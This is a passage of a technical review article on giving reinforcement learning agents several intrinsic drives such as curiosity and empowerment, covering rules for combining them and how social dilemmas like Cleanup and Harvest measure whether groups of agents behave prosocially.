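# Combining several intrinsic drives in one artificial agent, and whether the mix makes groups of agents more prosocial

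## What intrinsic drives are and how prosocial behaviour is measured

An intrinsic drive is a reward that an artificial agent computes for itself, either instead of or in addition to the reward from its task. Curiosity, the best-known example, rewards the agent for encountering things it could not predict. Empowerment rewards it for being in a position to affect what happens next. Researchers first developed these drives to help a single agent explore or to give it something to do without a task. Some now put several drives into one agent and study what happens when a group of such agents shares an environment. In the research agenda *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) asks whether such drives lead to communication and cooperation.

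To determine whether combining intrinsic drives makes groups of agents more prosocial, we need to know exactly what each drive rewards and be able to tell helpful behaviour from behaviour that only happens to benefit the group.

### Rewards from the task and rewards from the agent

Almost all of this work uses reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state *s* (a position on a map, say). It takes an action *a*, receives a number called the reward, and lands in a new state. Its policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect, with later rewards counting for less. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the goal as

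J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here R is the reward, E is the average over the states and actions the policy leads to, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Several of the experiments on cooperation use γ = 0.99. At that value, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of the same reward now, and one 1,000 steps away is worth almost nothing. This matters for cooperation because the benefits of giving something up for the group tend to come late.

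When several agents share a world, each has its own policy and its own reward, which depends on what the others do. For each agent, the others are part of the environment, so its environment keeps changing as they learn.

Extrinsic reward is whatever the task supplies, such as one point per apple. It can be so rare that an agent never finds it by trial and error. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the room furthest from the start. The agent never reached the goal with that reward alone, but it typically learned to get there every time once a curiosity reward was added.

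"Intrinsic motivation" is the usual name for rewards of this second sort, but researchers use the phrase in two different ways. Work on exploration uses it fairly strictly. Belikov reserves it for rewards that an agent computes only from what it observes in its lifetime, with no access to hidden facts about the environment. Curiosity and empowerment both qualify. Work on cooperation uses the phrase more loosely. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, report that the field normally applies it to "any interpretable term added to a reward function". They add that such a term is mathematically the same as shaping, the old practice of adding extra rewards to steer learning. The only difference is that the researcher interprets the term as a mechanism inside the agent. Under this looser definition,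 a penalty for earning more than one's neighbours and a taste for a good reputation are both intrinsic motivations.

The looser usage can make a result sound more surprising than it is. If a designer penalises agents for out-earning the others and they start to share, that is close to what the penalty was meant to encourage. It would be a discovery if agents with only curiosity started to share. It therefore helps to sort drives by their inputs. A self-regarding drive depends only on the agent's own observations and prospects, while an other-regarding drive uses another agent's reward, state or options. Other-regarding drives can also be awkward to build. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) point out in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that earlier social drives relied either on rewards hand-made for one environment or on letting agents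 see what the others earned. In training, either kind of drive is usually one term in a weighted sum with the extrinsic reward.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

The simplest curiosity reward is prediction error. The agent carries a forward model, a neural network that takes the current observation and action and predicts what comes next. The worse the prediction, the larger the reward. Burda and colleagues write it as

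rₜ = −log p( φ(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ, aₜ )

where xₜ is what the agent sees and φ boils the raw image down to a shorter list of features. An outcome with high probability under the model earns little, and an improbable one earns a lot. (In practice they used the squared distance between the predicted and the actual features, which comes to the same thing under a simple assumption about the noise.) As the model trains on a place, its errors there shrink, the reward dries up, and the agent does better by going somewhere else.

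They ran agents on this reward alone, with no score and no signal that a game had ended, in 54 environments. In 75% of the Atari games, one version of the curious agent collected more points than an agent acting at random. In Breakout, for example, the remaining pattern gets more complicated as the ball knocks out bricks, so hitting bricks keeps the predictions difficult. Running out of lives resets the wall to a pattern the agent has seen many times, so staying alive also earns more reward. An onlooker would say the agent was trying to win, though its reward contained nothing about winning. Similarly, agents that look as if they are trying to help may have no reward for helping.

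*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a popular alternative that needs no forward model. It uses a neural network *f* whose random weights are frozen, so that for any observation *x* it outputs an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. A second network, *f̂*, trains on the agent's experience to reproduce those numbers, and the curiosity reward is its remaining error, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖². Neural networks tend to do well on inputs that resemble their training data and badly on others, so the error is small for familiar observations and large for new ones. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known for rarely giving points, an agent with only this reward consistently found more than half of the rooms. When the game score was added to the reward, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

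Rewarding an agent for prediction error has a well-known flaw, called the noisy-television problem. A curious agent in front of a screen showing static can never predict the next frame, so its error and reward stay high and it keeps watching. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives a more everyday example, an agent that keeps watching tree leaves move in a breeze. The large-scale study tested the problem by adding a television to its maze, along with an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although the agents sometimes came to reach the goal reliably if the runs were long enough.

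Random network distillation should in theory escape this. The frozen network always gives the same output for the same input, so there is no randomness in the thing to be predicted. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, found that the escape depends on what the input is. They built a grid of 30 by 30 cells. In one half, every cell shows its own fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the other half, the simulator draws a fresh random pattern at every visit. The agent starts on the noisy side of the boundary and trains a model of what each cell displays. After 35,000 steps they measured the model's error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs:

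| Exploration reward | Error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |
| Improvement in prediction | 2.94 |
| Random network distillation on the pixels | 6.84 |
| Random network distillation on the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus its estimated unlearnable part | 1.86 |

A model that guessed mid-grey for every pixel would score 7.07, so the agent with raw prediction error had learned nothing about the half it could have learned. Distillation on the pixels did hardly better. The frozen network's output for a given pattern never changes, but patterns on the noisy side almost never repeat, so every frame counts as new. Distillation works when it uses the agent's position instead, because a cell the agent has visited often is familiar whatever its screen shows.

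Bhaskara and Wang introduced the method in the last row. A second network estimates how much error will remain once the model has learned all it can, and the agent is rewarded only for error above that level. The test world is tiny, designed with noise on one side and pattern on the other, and its lack of obstacles favours random wandering. Even so, the results show that rewards called "curiosity" can have opposite effects in the same environment. In a group, the other agents are also hard to predict, so a curious agent may be drawn to them for that reason alone, even if its reward doesn't depend on how they fare.

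### Empowerment

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle waiting. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to introduce a drive towards being prepared, or keeping one's options open. Empowerment puts a number on the options. It borrows a quantity from information theory, channel capacity, which is the largest amount of information a channel can carry reliably. Here the channel runs from what the agent does to what it later perceives. For a single step, Belikov gives the definition as

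E(s) = max over p(a|s) of I(A; S′ | s)

A is the action, S′ is the next state, and I is the mutual information between them, the number of bits that knowing one gives about the other. It splits into two parts:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. H(S′ | s) is large when many different next states can follow. H(S′ | A, s) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, and it is subtracted because the agent does not control outcomes that vary on their own. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions in state *s*, so empowerment does not depend on what the agent usually does there.

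An agent in the middle of an open grid can move up, down, left or right. Each move always succeeds and leads to a different cell. If the agent picks each move with probability ¼, the entropy of the next state is −4 × ¼ × log₂ ¼ = 2 bits. The move fully determines the next state, so the subtracted part is zero. No other mix of moves gives a higher value, so E(s) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

In a corner, two of the agent's moves run into a wall and leave it where it is. Three outcomes remain, so its empowerment drops to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. If walls block every move, its empowerment is zero. Noise also lowers empowerment. On a slippery floor, where a move goes the intended way 70% of the time and in each of the other three directions 10% of the time, an agent in the open can still end up in any of four cells, but its empowerment is only about 0.64 bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*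 (2026) gives the general rule that, with perfect control, empowerment is log₂ N bits for N distinguishable outcomes. It calls empowerment "a measure of possibility, not actual reward".

One step is often too short to measure an agent's empowerment. Belikov describes a toy world where the agent presses 0 or 1 twice and then sees whether the two presses differed. Neither press can be identified on its own from what is visible at the next step, so one-step empowerment is zero, but the pair of presses controls one full bit. Most definitions therefore use a sequence of actions. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) also adds a "sensor", which picks out the parts of the future state that count. The choice of sensor could matter a great deal in a group. An agent benefits from others keeping out of its way if its sensor covers its own position, but from being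 able to move them about if the sensor covers theirs.

An empowerment drive can trap an agent, much as a noisy television can trap a curious one. The agent can settle next to a switch with many settings and flip it indefinitely, since the switch is easy to control and offers many distinct outcomes. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy". It is nearly the opposite of curiosity's failure, because the agent fully controls the switch and can soon predict it, but can do neither with television static. Salge and colleagues accordingly describe the two drives as complements. A familiar place with many options completely satisfies an empowerment drive but leaves a curious agent with nothing to gain.

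In these basic forms both drives are self-regarding. Another agent enters the sum only as an obstacle, a tool or a source of surprise. (Homeostatic drives, which reward an agent for keeping something like its energy level near a set point, are self-regarding in the same way.)

### Cleanup and Harvest

The usual test of whether agents treat each other well is a social dilemma, in which each agent does better by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. Two video-game-like versions, Cleanup and Harvest, appear often in this literature. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) set out the standard rules in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. Five agents move around a grid for 1,000 steps, and each sees only a window of 15 by 15 cells around itself. Picking an apple earns 1 point. Agents can also fire a beam at one another. The agent that fires loses 1 point, and an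 agent that is hit loses 50.

In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard away from a river that steadily fills with waste. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and past a certain level they stop growing. Each episode starts with no apples and no growth, so at least one agent has to clean the river before any can eat. Cleaning earns no reward and requires leaving the orchard, so an agent cannot clean and pick apples at the same time. Each agent therefore does best by staying in the orchard while the others clean.

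In Harvest, apples grow back at a rate that depends on how many are left nearby, and not at all if none are left within a certain radius. Whoever takes the last apple in a cluster gains one point immediately, but the group loses every apple that would have grown there later. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) uses a variant called HarvestPatch, which divides the apples into separate patches so that the damage is easy to trace. Each patch stops producing apples permanently once its last apple is taken.

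The beam lets agents punish freeloaders, but every hit takes 51 points out of the group's total, and the agent that punishes loses points for a benefit that goes to everyone. Learning agents begin by firing the beam constantly. McKee and colleagues found that selfish populations started with negative scores for this reason, then learned to leave each other alone but improved no further. Their average total in Cleanup at the end of training was −9.9 points, which means that practically nobody cleaned. Hughes and colleagues report that self-interested agents trained from scratch generally do not learn to cooperate in such games unless researchers modify them.

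### What the scores measure

The standard measure is collective return, the sum of all the agents' extrinsic rewards over an episode. Intrinsic rewards stay out of it, or a group could raise its score by being curious. In a game where selfishness ruins everyone, a high total looks like good evidence of cooperation. It does not show who got the apples, though, so researchers often add a measure of equality. Jaques and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, an index of inequality familiar from statistics on income:

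G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ rᵢ)

N is the number of agents and rᵢ is what agent *i* earned. Equality is 1 − G, which is 1 when all earn the same. The formula divides by the group's total, so it behaves badly when fines drag the total towards zero. McKee and colleagues also report the median return, the amount the middle agent earns. Three invented groups of five show how the measures come apart:

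| What each agent earned | Collective return | Equality | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 500 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 125, 125, 125, 125, 0 | 500 | 0.8 | 125 |
| 500, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 500 | 0.2 | 0 |

Real experiments have produced results similar to the bottom row. When McKee and colleagues gave every agent in a population a strong preference for others' rewards over its own, total reward in HarvestPatch rose to 1,553, from 588 for selfish populations, but equality fell from 0.90 to 0.29. Most agents had settled into supporting the harvest while a few ate it.

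Sustainability means that the resource lasts, and one way to measure it is by what agents refrain from doing. In HarvestPatch, McKee and colleagues give each agent an abstention score, which is 1 if the agent never takes the last apple in a patch and falls as it takes more of these apples or takes them earlier. For Cleanup, they count how much waste each agent removes. Prosocial behaviour is behaviour that benefits others, especially when the agent gives something up to do it, and counting acts is a better guide to it than any total. Abstaining from apples is weaker evidence than cleaning the river, because an agent can much more easily abstain by accident.

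Jaques and colleagues ran into this problem in Harvest. In some training runs, one agent failed to learn to pick apples, and those groups earned very high collective returns because the apples had time to grow back, even though no agent had given anything up for another. They excluded those runs, as earlier work had done, and also reported collective returns weighted by equality. The second row of the table above shows the same pattern. The usual cross-checks help little there, because equality is still 0.8 and the median is higher than in the group that shares perfectly. The incompetent agent would even get a perfect abstention score.

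Coordination raises a related problem, because agents coordinate whenever their actions fit together, whether or not anyone benefits. In the large-scale curiosity study, Burda and colleagues used a curiosity reward to train both paddles in a game of Pong. The rallies grew longer until they exceeded what the game emulator could handle. The two sides were coordinating, but neither was helping the other, and neither was rewarded for the score. There was also only one learner, a single network with separate outputs for the two paddles. Price-fixing among firms is coordination too, but it would be strange to call it prosocial.

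A particular partner's welfare can be measured by the partner's own return or by the options the partner has. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures these options by computing empowerment for a human who shares a world with a robot, treating the robot's behaviour as part of the human's environment. The human's empowerment falls when the robot gets in the way, even if the human doesn't want anything at that moment.

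Jaques and colleagues tested whether an agent would help a partner locked in a box. The agent could open the box or ignore it and eat from an endless supply of apples outside. After training, an ordinary agent opened the box in 0% of episodes. An agent with an influence reward, which it earns by changing what other agents do, opened it in 88%, usually within the first few steps. This is clearly prosocial if measured by the partner's return. But the influence reward has no term for the partner's apples. It depends only on the effect on the partner's behaviour, and opening the box has the largest effect available. The researchers warn that an agent may be able to influence another in uncooperative ways. If locking the box changed the partner's behaviour more than opening it, the same reward would favour locking it.

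## Rules for combining several drives in one agent

An agent's drives will often favour different actions, so a designer who gives it more than one also has to give it a rule for choosing. The rule can matter as much as the drives. Suppose an agent can take one of three actions, and each action has a score between 0 and 1 for how well it serves curiosity, empowerment and energy (the numbers are invented):

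| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Empowerment | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Energy | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Average of the three | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Weakest of the three | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

An agent that weights the drives equally chooses A, and one that puts energy first chooses B. An agent that maximises its least satisfied drive chooses C, which satisfies every drive only moderately.

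Suppose A becomes familiar and its curiosity score falls to 0.3. A's average drops to 0.27, and the equal-weight agent switches to B, although nothing outside the agent has changed. The other two agents make the same choices as before.

### A fixed weighted sum

The simplest rule multiplies each drive's reward by a weight that never changes and adds up the results:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Yu and colleagues give the common form for combining one intrinsic reward with one task reward as r = λ·r_int + (1 − λ)·r_ext, with λ between 0 and 1. Many experiments instead add λ·r_int to the full task reward. Under both rules, the drives trade off at a constant rate, so enough novelty can make up for any loss of energy, even when the battery is nearly flat.

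New systems still use this rule. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, built a simulated household agent in which a language model proposes goals and weighs them by a fixed list of seven weights, for values such as achievement and stimulation. They had to add diminishing returns for repeated actions, because otherwise an agent may go on cleaning a table that is already clean. (The psychological theory they started from also includes benevolence. Since nobody else lives in the house, they merged it with rule-following into "stewardship", which means looking after the home.)

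The weights need tuning, and a good weight for one task can be a bad one for another. Ziki measured this in small grid puzzles that all have the same controls (*Meta-learning Adaptive Intrinsic Reward Weighting for Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The best weight on curiosity was 0.01 for crossing a large empty room and 0.001 for fetching a key and unlocking a door. Agents that learned the door puzzle with the empty room's weight did significantly worse than agents with no curiosity. Using the door puzzle's weight in the empty room did no significant harm.

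Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that some of the best available trade-offs never score highest under any set of fixed weights. In the example, C is one of these if we leave out empowerment. With a weight of w on curiosity and 1 − w on energy, C beats A only if w is below about 0.09 and beats B only if w is above about 0.64, so no weight makes C win. Yet C is the right choice for a designer who wants as much curiosity as possible with an energy score of at least 0.45.

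### Drives on different scales

The effect of a drive's weight depends on the units of that drive. Empowerment is measured in bits, prediction error in squared distances between lists of features, and energy in whatever unit the designer picked. If the curiosity scores in the example were ten times larger, A would total 9.5, B 3.1 and C 4.85. Curiosity would supply 9 of A's 9.5 points, and the other two drives would have little effect.

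The usual remedy is to rescale each reward by how much it varies. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, do this separately for every batch of experience:

I⁺ = max(0, (I − μ) / σ)

I is the raw prediction error, μ is its average over the batch and σ is its standard deviation. A tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero. Anything less surprising than average gets no reward.

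Raw prediction error fades as the agent learns, but rescaling it by the current spread has the awkward side effect of keeping the reward from fading too. Errors of 10, 20 and 30 in an early batch become rewards of 0, 0 and about 1.2. Errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in a much later batch become the same rewards, even though they are a hundred times smaller. Consistent with this, curiosity rewards with a fixed weight stayed roughly constant throughout training in Nguyen and Nguyen's experiments.

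*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a bonus that never fades may also pull the agent's final policy away from the best one. One kind of extra reward, potential-based shaping, provably avoids this problem. It gives every state a fixed rating, and the bonus for moving between two states is essentially the difference between their ratings, so an agent gains nothing by going round in circles. Most intrinsic rewards have no such guarantee.

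### A separate value estimate for each drive

Most reinforcement learners estimate values, meaning the total discounted reward they can expect from a given state onwards. An agent with several drives can add up the rewards and estimate one value, or it can estimate a value for each drive and mix them when it updates its policy. In the second case the mixture is usually of advantages. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the agent does on average in that state:

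A(s, a) = w₁A₁(s, a) + w₂A₂(s, a) + … + wₙAₙ(s, a)

For any given policy, adding separate value estimates for each drive gives the same result as adding the rewards first, as long as all the drives share a discount factor and count rewards over the same period. Separate estimates matter when those differ. A game score stops counting when the episode ends, but a designer may want curiosity to count beyond that point, because the agent keeps what it has learned. Separate estimates also require more tuning. Ziki chose to let curiosity end with the episode so that a single value estimate and a single weight would be enough, since separate advantages would have required searching over two weights.

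Separate estimates also matter for rules other than a sum. Suppose an agent eats on one step, getting 1 for energy and 0 for curiosity, and explores on the next, getting 0 for energy and 1 for curiosity. If its reward at each step is the lower of the two drives' rewards, it gets 0 on both steps and would never learn this sequence, even though it serves both drives well. If the agent instead adds up each drive's rewards over time and then takes the lower total, it gets 1.

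### Weights that change over time

If curiosity is most useful early on, the designer can phase it out:

rₜ = r_ext,ₜ + ηₜ · r_int,ₜ

The weight ηₜ shrinks during training, for instance by a fixed percentage per step. This assumes that the designer knows roughly how long exploration should take. The schedule does not depend on what the agent has learned, and in a group the other agents may change their behaviour long after curiosity has faded.

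Ziki describes a more intricate schedule, which Alet and colleagues found by testing 2,500 candidate formulas in a game about landing a spacecraft:

r̂ₜ = [ (1 + r_int − t/T) · r_int + (t/T) · r_ext ] / (1 + r_int)

T is the length of training. At the start, t/T is 0 and the formula reduces to r_int, so only curiosity drives the agent. At the end, if little is left to be curious about, the formula reduces to the task reward. Alet and colleagues also applied the formula to their comparison agents. As Ziki notes, this shrank the task reward of an agent with zero curiosity to almost nothing early in training, which makes it hard to tell how much the formula contributed.

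Other methods learn the weights. Nguyen and Nguyen train a small network that gives curiosity a different weight β(s) in each state, so that the total reward is

r = r_ext + α · β(s) · I⁺

where α is a fixed overall strength. The network raises β in states where weighted curiosity tends to come before high task reward, and lowers it elsewhere. They compared this with five fixed weights, and with no curiosity, on five grid puzzles. On four of them the agents with learned weights picked up the task faster and varied less between runs. On the fifth, a large empty room, there was no clear advantage. The task reward there was zero on almost every attempt, so the network had no correlation to learn from and β stayed near its starting value.

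The adaptive method used an α of 0.001, but Nguyen and Nguyen's formula for fixed weights has no such factor. If the experiments followed the formulas, the fixed-weight agents received curiosity rewards roughly a thousand times larger, and much of the difference in results between the two methods could be due to scale.

Ziki trained a network to set the weight from step to step. It has a memory, and it reads the rescaled task reward, the rescaled curiosity reward and the agent's latest action. To train it, Ziki made pairs of slightly altered copies, used each copy to train a fresh agent from scratch, and adjusted the network towards the copy in each pair whose agent had earned more task reward over its whole training. This used only the empty room and the door puzzle. The tests were on puzzles the network had never seen, with 30 agents per method, and the highest possible score was just under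 1:

| Weighting method | Key, door and goal (four room sizes) | Key, door and object to pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weight | 0.533 | 0.284 |
| Learned weight, network cannot see the agent's actions | 0.012 | 0.000 |

On both kinds of puzzle, agents with the learned weight beat agents with a tuned fixed weight and agents without curiosity. On the second kind, they scored roughly a hundred times as much.

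It is less clear that the network was balancing curiosity against the task. Ziki believes the network needs the actions to identify which task the agent faces. But a network that receives the actions as input could also raise the weight whenever the agent opens a door, which would amount to a bonus for opening doors. In the smallest room with a door and a goal, the average weight was higher at the door (about 0.08) than on ordinary floor (about 0.03), though Ziki did not see this pattern consistently elsewhere.

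Some methods make broader choices than setting the weight in each state. Nguyen and Nguyen describe one that switches between several curiosity rewards, choosing whichever seems to bring the most task reward. They also describe Agent57, which picks from a family of policies with different strengths of curiosity. *SuS* (2026) applies learned weights to two intrinsic signals, one that favours a coherent strategy and one that favours surprising strategies. The balance is meant to shift towards surprise as training goes on.

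Nguyen and Nguyen's method and Ziki's both use the task reward to set the weight on curiosity. An agent with only intrinsic drives would have no task reward from which to learn the weights. If each agent learned its weights from its own task reward, it would tend to lower the weight on any drive that reduces that reward, including concern for other agents' welfare.

### Multiplying, taking the largest and taking turns

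Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model*, compared the weighted sum with three alternatives:

- Product: r = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ
- Maximum: r = max(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)
- Cycle: r = rᵢ, where i moves on to the next drive at every step

In the worked example, multiplying the drive scores favours C, because a low score on any drive lowers the whole product. Taking the maximum favours A, and then B once A is familiar. If the agent followed one drive at a time, it would choose A for curiosity, C for empowerment and B for energy.

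Yuan and colleagues tried every combination of up to four curiosity rewards in 16 game environments. The cycle was the most reliable rule. The product did badly in puzzles with long chains of sub-tasks but well in a few games with changing surroundings. The maximum could lead an agent to explore some areas too much. Combinations of three rewards tended to do best in grid puzzles, and combinations of two in the more varied arcade-style games, where performance sometimes fell as more rewards were added.

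It isn't clear why taking turns should work better than adding. An agent that earns each of three rewards on every third step collects about a third of each in the long run, close to what it would get from a sum with weights of one third. Some of the advantage may again come from scale, because Yuan and colleagues tuned the overall strength of the intrinsic reward for each set of games but not for each rule. All four drives were also forms of curiosity, so they rarely conflicted as strongly as curiosity and the need to recharge would.

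### Needs before curiosity

Under a strict priority order, the drives are ranked and the agent uses a lower one only to break ties in the one above. If energy ranks first, the agent takes B, and curiosity almost never affects its choices. A more practical version sets a minimum energy score and has the agent maximise curiosity among the options that meet it. This minimum must be chosen as carefully as any weight. In the example, the agent takes A if the minimum is 0.4, C if it is 0.45 and B if it is 0.5.

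Al-Husaini and Rolf, in *Getting Priorities Right*, tested a softer kind of priority. Their agent keeps a separate value Vₖ for each drive and chooses the action that maximises

V = −Σₖ exp(−(Vₖ − cₖ))

Because of the exponential, a shortfall in one drive hurts more than an equal surplus in another helps. The constant cₖ gives a drive priority by adding an artificial shortfall. If c is 5 for energy and 0 for curiosity, and both values are at zero, a small gain in energy counts e⁵ (about 148) times as much as the same gain in curiosity. If the energy value rises to 5 while curiosity stays at zero, gains in the two count equally.

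If we treat the scores in the example as values and set every c to zero, the agent chooses C by a narrow margin. If we set c to 1 for energy, it chooses B. If we instead keep every c at zero and divide all the scores by ten, it chooses A, because the exponential is almost a straight line over such small numbers and the rule behaves like a sum. Designers therefore have to consider scale here too.

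Al-Husaini and Rolf compared their rule with a fixed weighted sum in two grid worlds. The agent starts in a sheltered corner with a few small resources, while richer ones lie further out among harmful cells. Moving costs energy. The curiosity reward is higher for cells the agent has seldom visited, and they had to rescale it by hand before any of their agents would explore properly. In half of the tests they merged energy and physical health into one need. Each test had ten runs of 100,000 steps, and they recorded how much of the time the total reward for a need was clearly negative:

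| World | Need | Weighted sum | Priority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Energy and health merged | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| Small | Energy | 96.5% | 1.7% |
| Small | Physical health | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Large | Energy and health merged | 91.4% | 2.2% |
| Large | Energy | 96.8% | 9.9% |
| Large | Physical health | 57.5% | 2.2% |

The priority rule did not make the agents worse at exploring. They found the distant resources faster in the small world and about as well in the large one.

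These differences are big, but they come from one weighted sum. Al-Husaini and Rolf gave the needs an advantage of 5 in their own rule, but they don't report searching for weights that would have favoured the needs in the sum. A linear agent with a much heavier weight on energy might have done better. Their results do show how easily curiosity can outweigh everything else when nobody has tuned the weights against it.

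### Whether one number can stand for several drives

The rules above raise an older question about whether a single reward can represent several drives. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in 2021 that maximising one reward is enough to produce intelligence, and that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives", where a scalar is a single number. They regarded methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases.

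Vamplew and colleagues replied that a single reward is the special case, because it is a vector of length one. Weighted sums miss some compromises, as C showed, and no single number can represent a strict priority order in general. An agent that learns about each reward separately can also adapt quickly when its priorities change, whereas one that has only seen the total has to learn again. They add that animals work this way. The value of food in the brain rises with hunger and the value of drink rises with thirst, so neither is worth a fixed amount of the other.

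Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what has to be true for one reward to be enough. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over everything that might happen to the agent, including gambles, and prove that a single reward can represent it if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

- **Completeness:** any two prospects can be compared, even if the result is a tie.
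- **Transitivity:** preferences never go round in a circle.
- **Independence:** if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of a third.
- **Continuity:** for any prospect ranked between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step in front of two prospects shrinks the gap between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

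A firm limit on one drive can break these axioms, though having several drives does not in itself. Suppose an agent wants as much curiosity as possible, provided that its energy does not fall on average. It can rest (curiosity 0, energy +1), potter about (curiosity 1, energy 0) or explore (curiosity 3, energy −1). Exploring breaks the limit, so the agent prefers pottering. Now mix each of the two with an even chance of resting. Pottering and resting averages 0.5 for curiosity and +0.5 for energy. Exploring and resting averages 1.5 for curiosity and 0 for energy, which meets the limit, so the agent now prefers the mix with exploring. This reversal violates independence, so no single reward that the agent maximises on average can reproduce its preferences.

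According to Bowling and colleagues, a vector can express more than a single reward, but any preferences that only a vector can represent must violate one of the conditions. Whether that is a problem with the single reward or with the preferences depends on whether one thinks a sensible agent has to meet the conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects to the completeness condition. Some goods may not be comparable, and a single reward rules out that possibility, so the paper recommends staying open to other ways of describing goals.

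Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, take a middle position. They accept that a single reward can combine several drives, even when the value of food shifts, because the reward can depend on how hungry the agent is. They see a problem with drives that act as survival limits, such as keeping the risk of death below a set limit while gathering food. They also cite work by Dulberg and colleagues in which agents made up of several competing "selves" did better in complex, changing environments than agents with one combined reward. That result is evidence about what is easier to learn, not about what a single reward can express.

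The objection about limits is narrower than it looks, because the reversal in the example comes from applying the limit to an average. In any one run, a battery either goes flat or it doesn't, and a single reward can handle that if a flat battery ends the run and all future reward. The agent would still accept a small risk of a flat battery for a large enough gain, and a designer who finds that unacceptable needs a constraint or a priority rule. Curiosity and empowerment have no such lethal limits. For an agent with only those two drives, the practical difficulty is finding weights that still work after the rewards have shifted.

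## Combining curiosity with empowerment in a single agent

The argument for giving one agent both curiosity and empowerment is that each drive can fail alone. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, picture a child with two new toys. One lights up whenever the child presses its button, and the other flickers at random. An agent driven only by curiosity could get stuck on the flickering toy, and an agent driven only by empowerment could get stuck on the button. The drives may also support each other over time. A child who learns to walk can reach new places to be curious about, and curiosity about those places is a reason to practise walking.

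### How each drive fails alone

*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) points out that noise attracts agents that seek novelty as well as those that seek prediction error. Adding an empowerment drive should draw these agents away from noise, because they can't control it. Curiosity should also keep an agent that seeks empowerment from staying with one toy, because the toy soon becomes familiar.

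Curiosity can also run out once the agent has learned everything in its world. Empowerment doesn't fade with familiarity, so it would still motivate the agent, though perhaps only to find a controllable spot and stay there. Belikov warns that any fixed set of drives can run out in a similar way. For example, an agent rewarded for making varied, structured images may end up cycling through a small set of them indefinitely.

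Whether empowerment really counteracts noise depends on how the designer measures curiosity. Once an agent's model is as good as it can get, its average surprise is H(S′ | A, s), the uncertainty that remains when it knows its own action. Empowerment subtracts exactly this quantity. If the designer adds the two rewards with equal weight, it cancels:

[ H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s) ] + H(S′ | A, s) = H(S′ | s)

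The combined reward favors varied outcomes, whether or not the agent controls them. Suppose a television shows one of 16 equally likely pictures at each step. Watching it gives the agent 4 bits of reward, all from surprise. A switch with four settings gives only 2 bits, all from empowerment, so the agent watches the television.

A better measure of curiosity solves most of this problem without empowerment. Learning progress, for example, rewards the agent only while its predictions improve, so the television soon yields no reward and the agent prefers the switch. Information gain can work in the same way, but Belikov points out that some versions measure what the agent learns about the current state of the world, when what matters is what it learns about the world's rules. Such a version rewards the agent with log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits for every throw of a fair die, however many times the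 agent has thrown it.

### Information flowing in two directions

An early attempt to put both drives into one framework came from Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018), in *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning*. They treated curiosity as information flowing from the world to the agent, and empowerment as information flowing from the agent to the world. Each flow is a directed information, which means that it counts only the influence of earlier events on later ones. Using earlier work by Tiomkin and Tishby, they broke each flow into a contribution per step:

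- World to agent: I(Sₜ₊₁; Aₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ)
- Agent to world: I(Aₜ; Sₜ₊₁ | sₜ)

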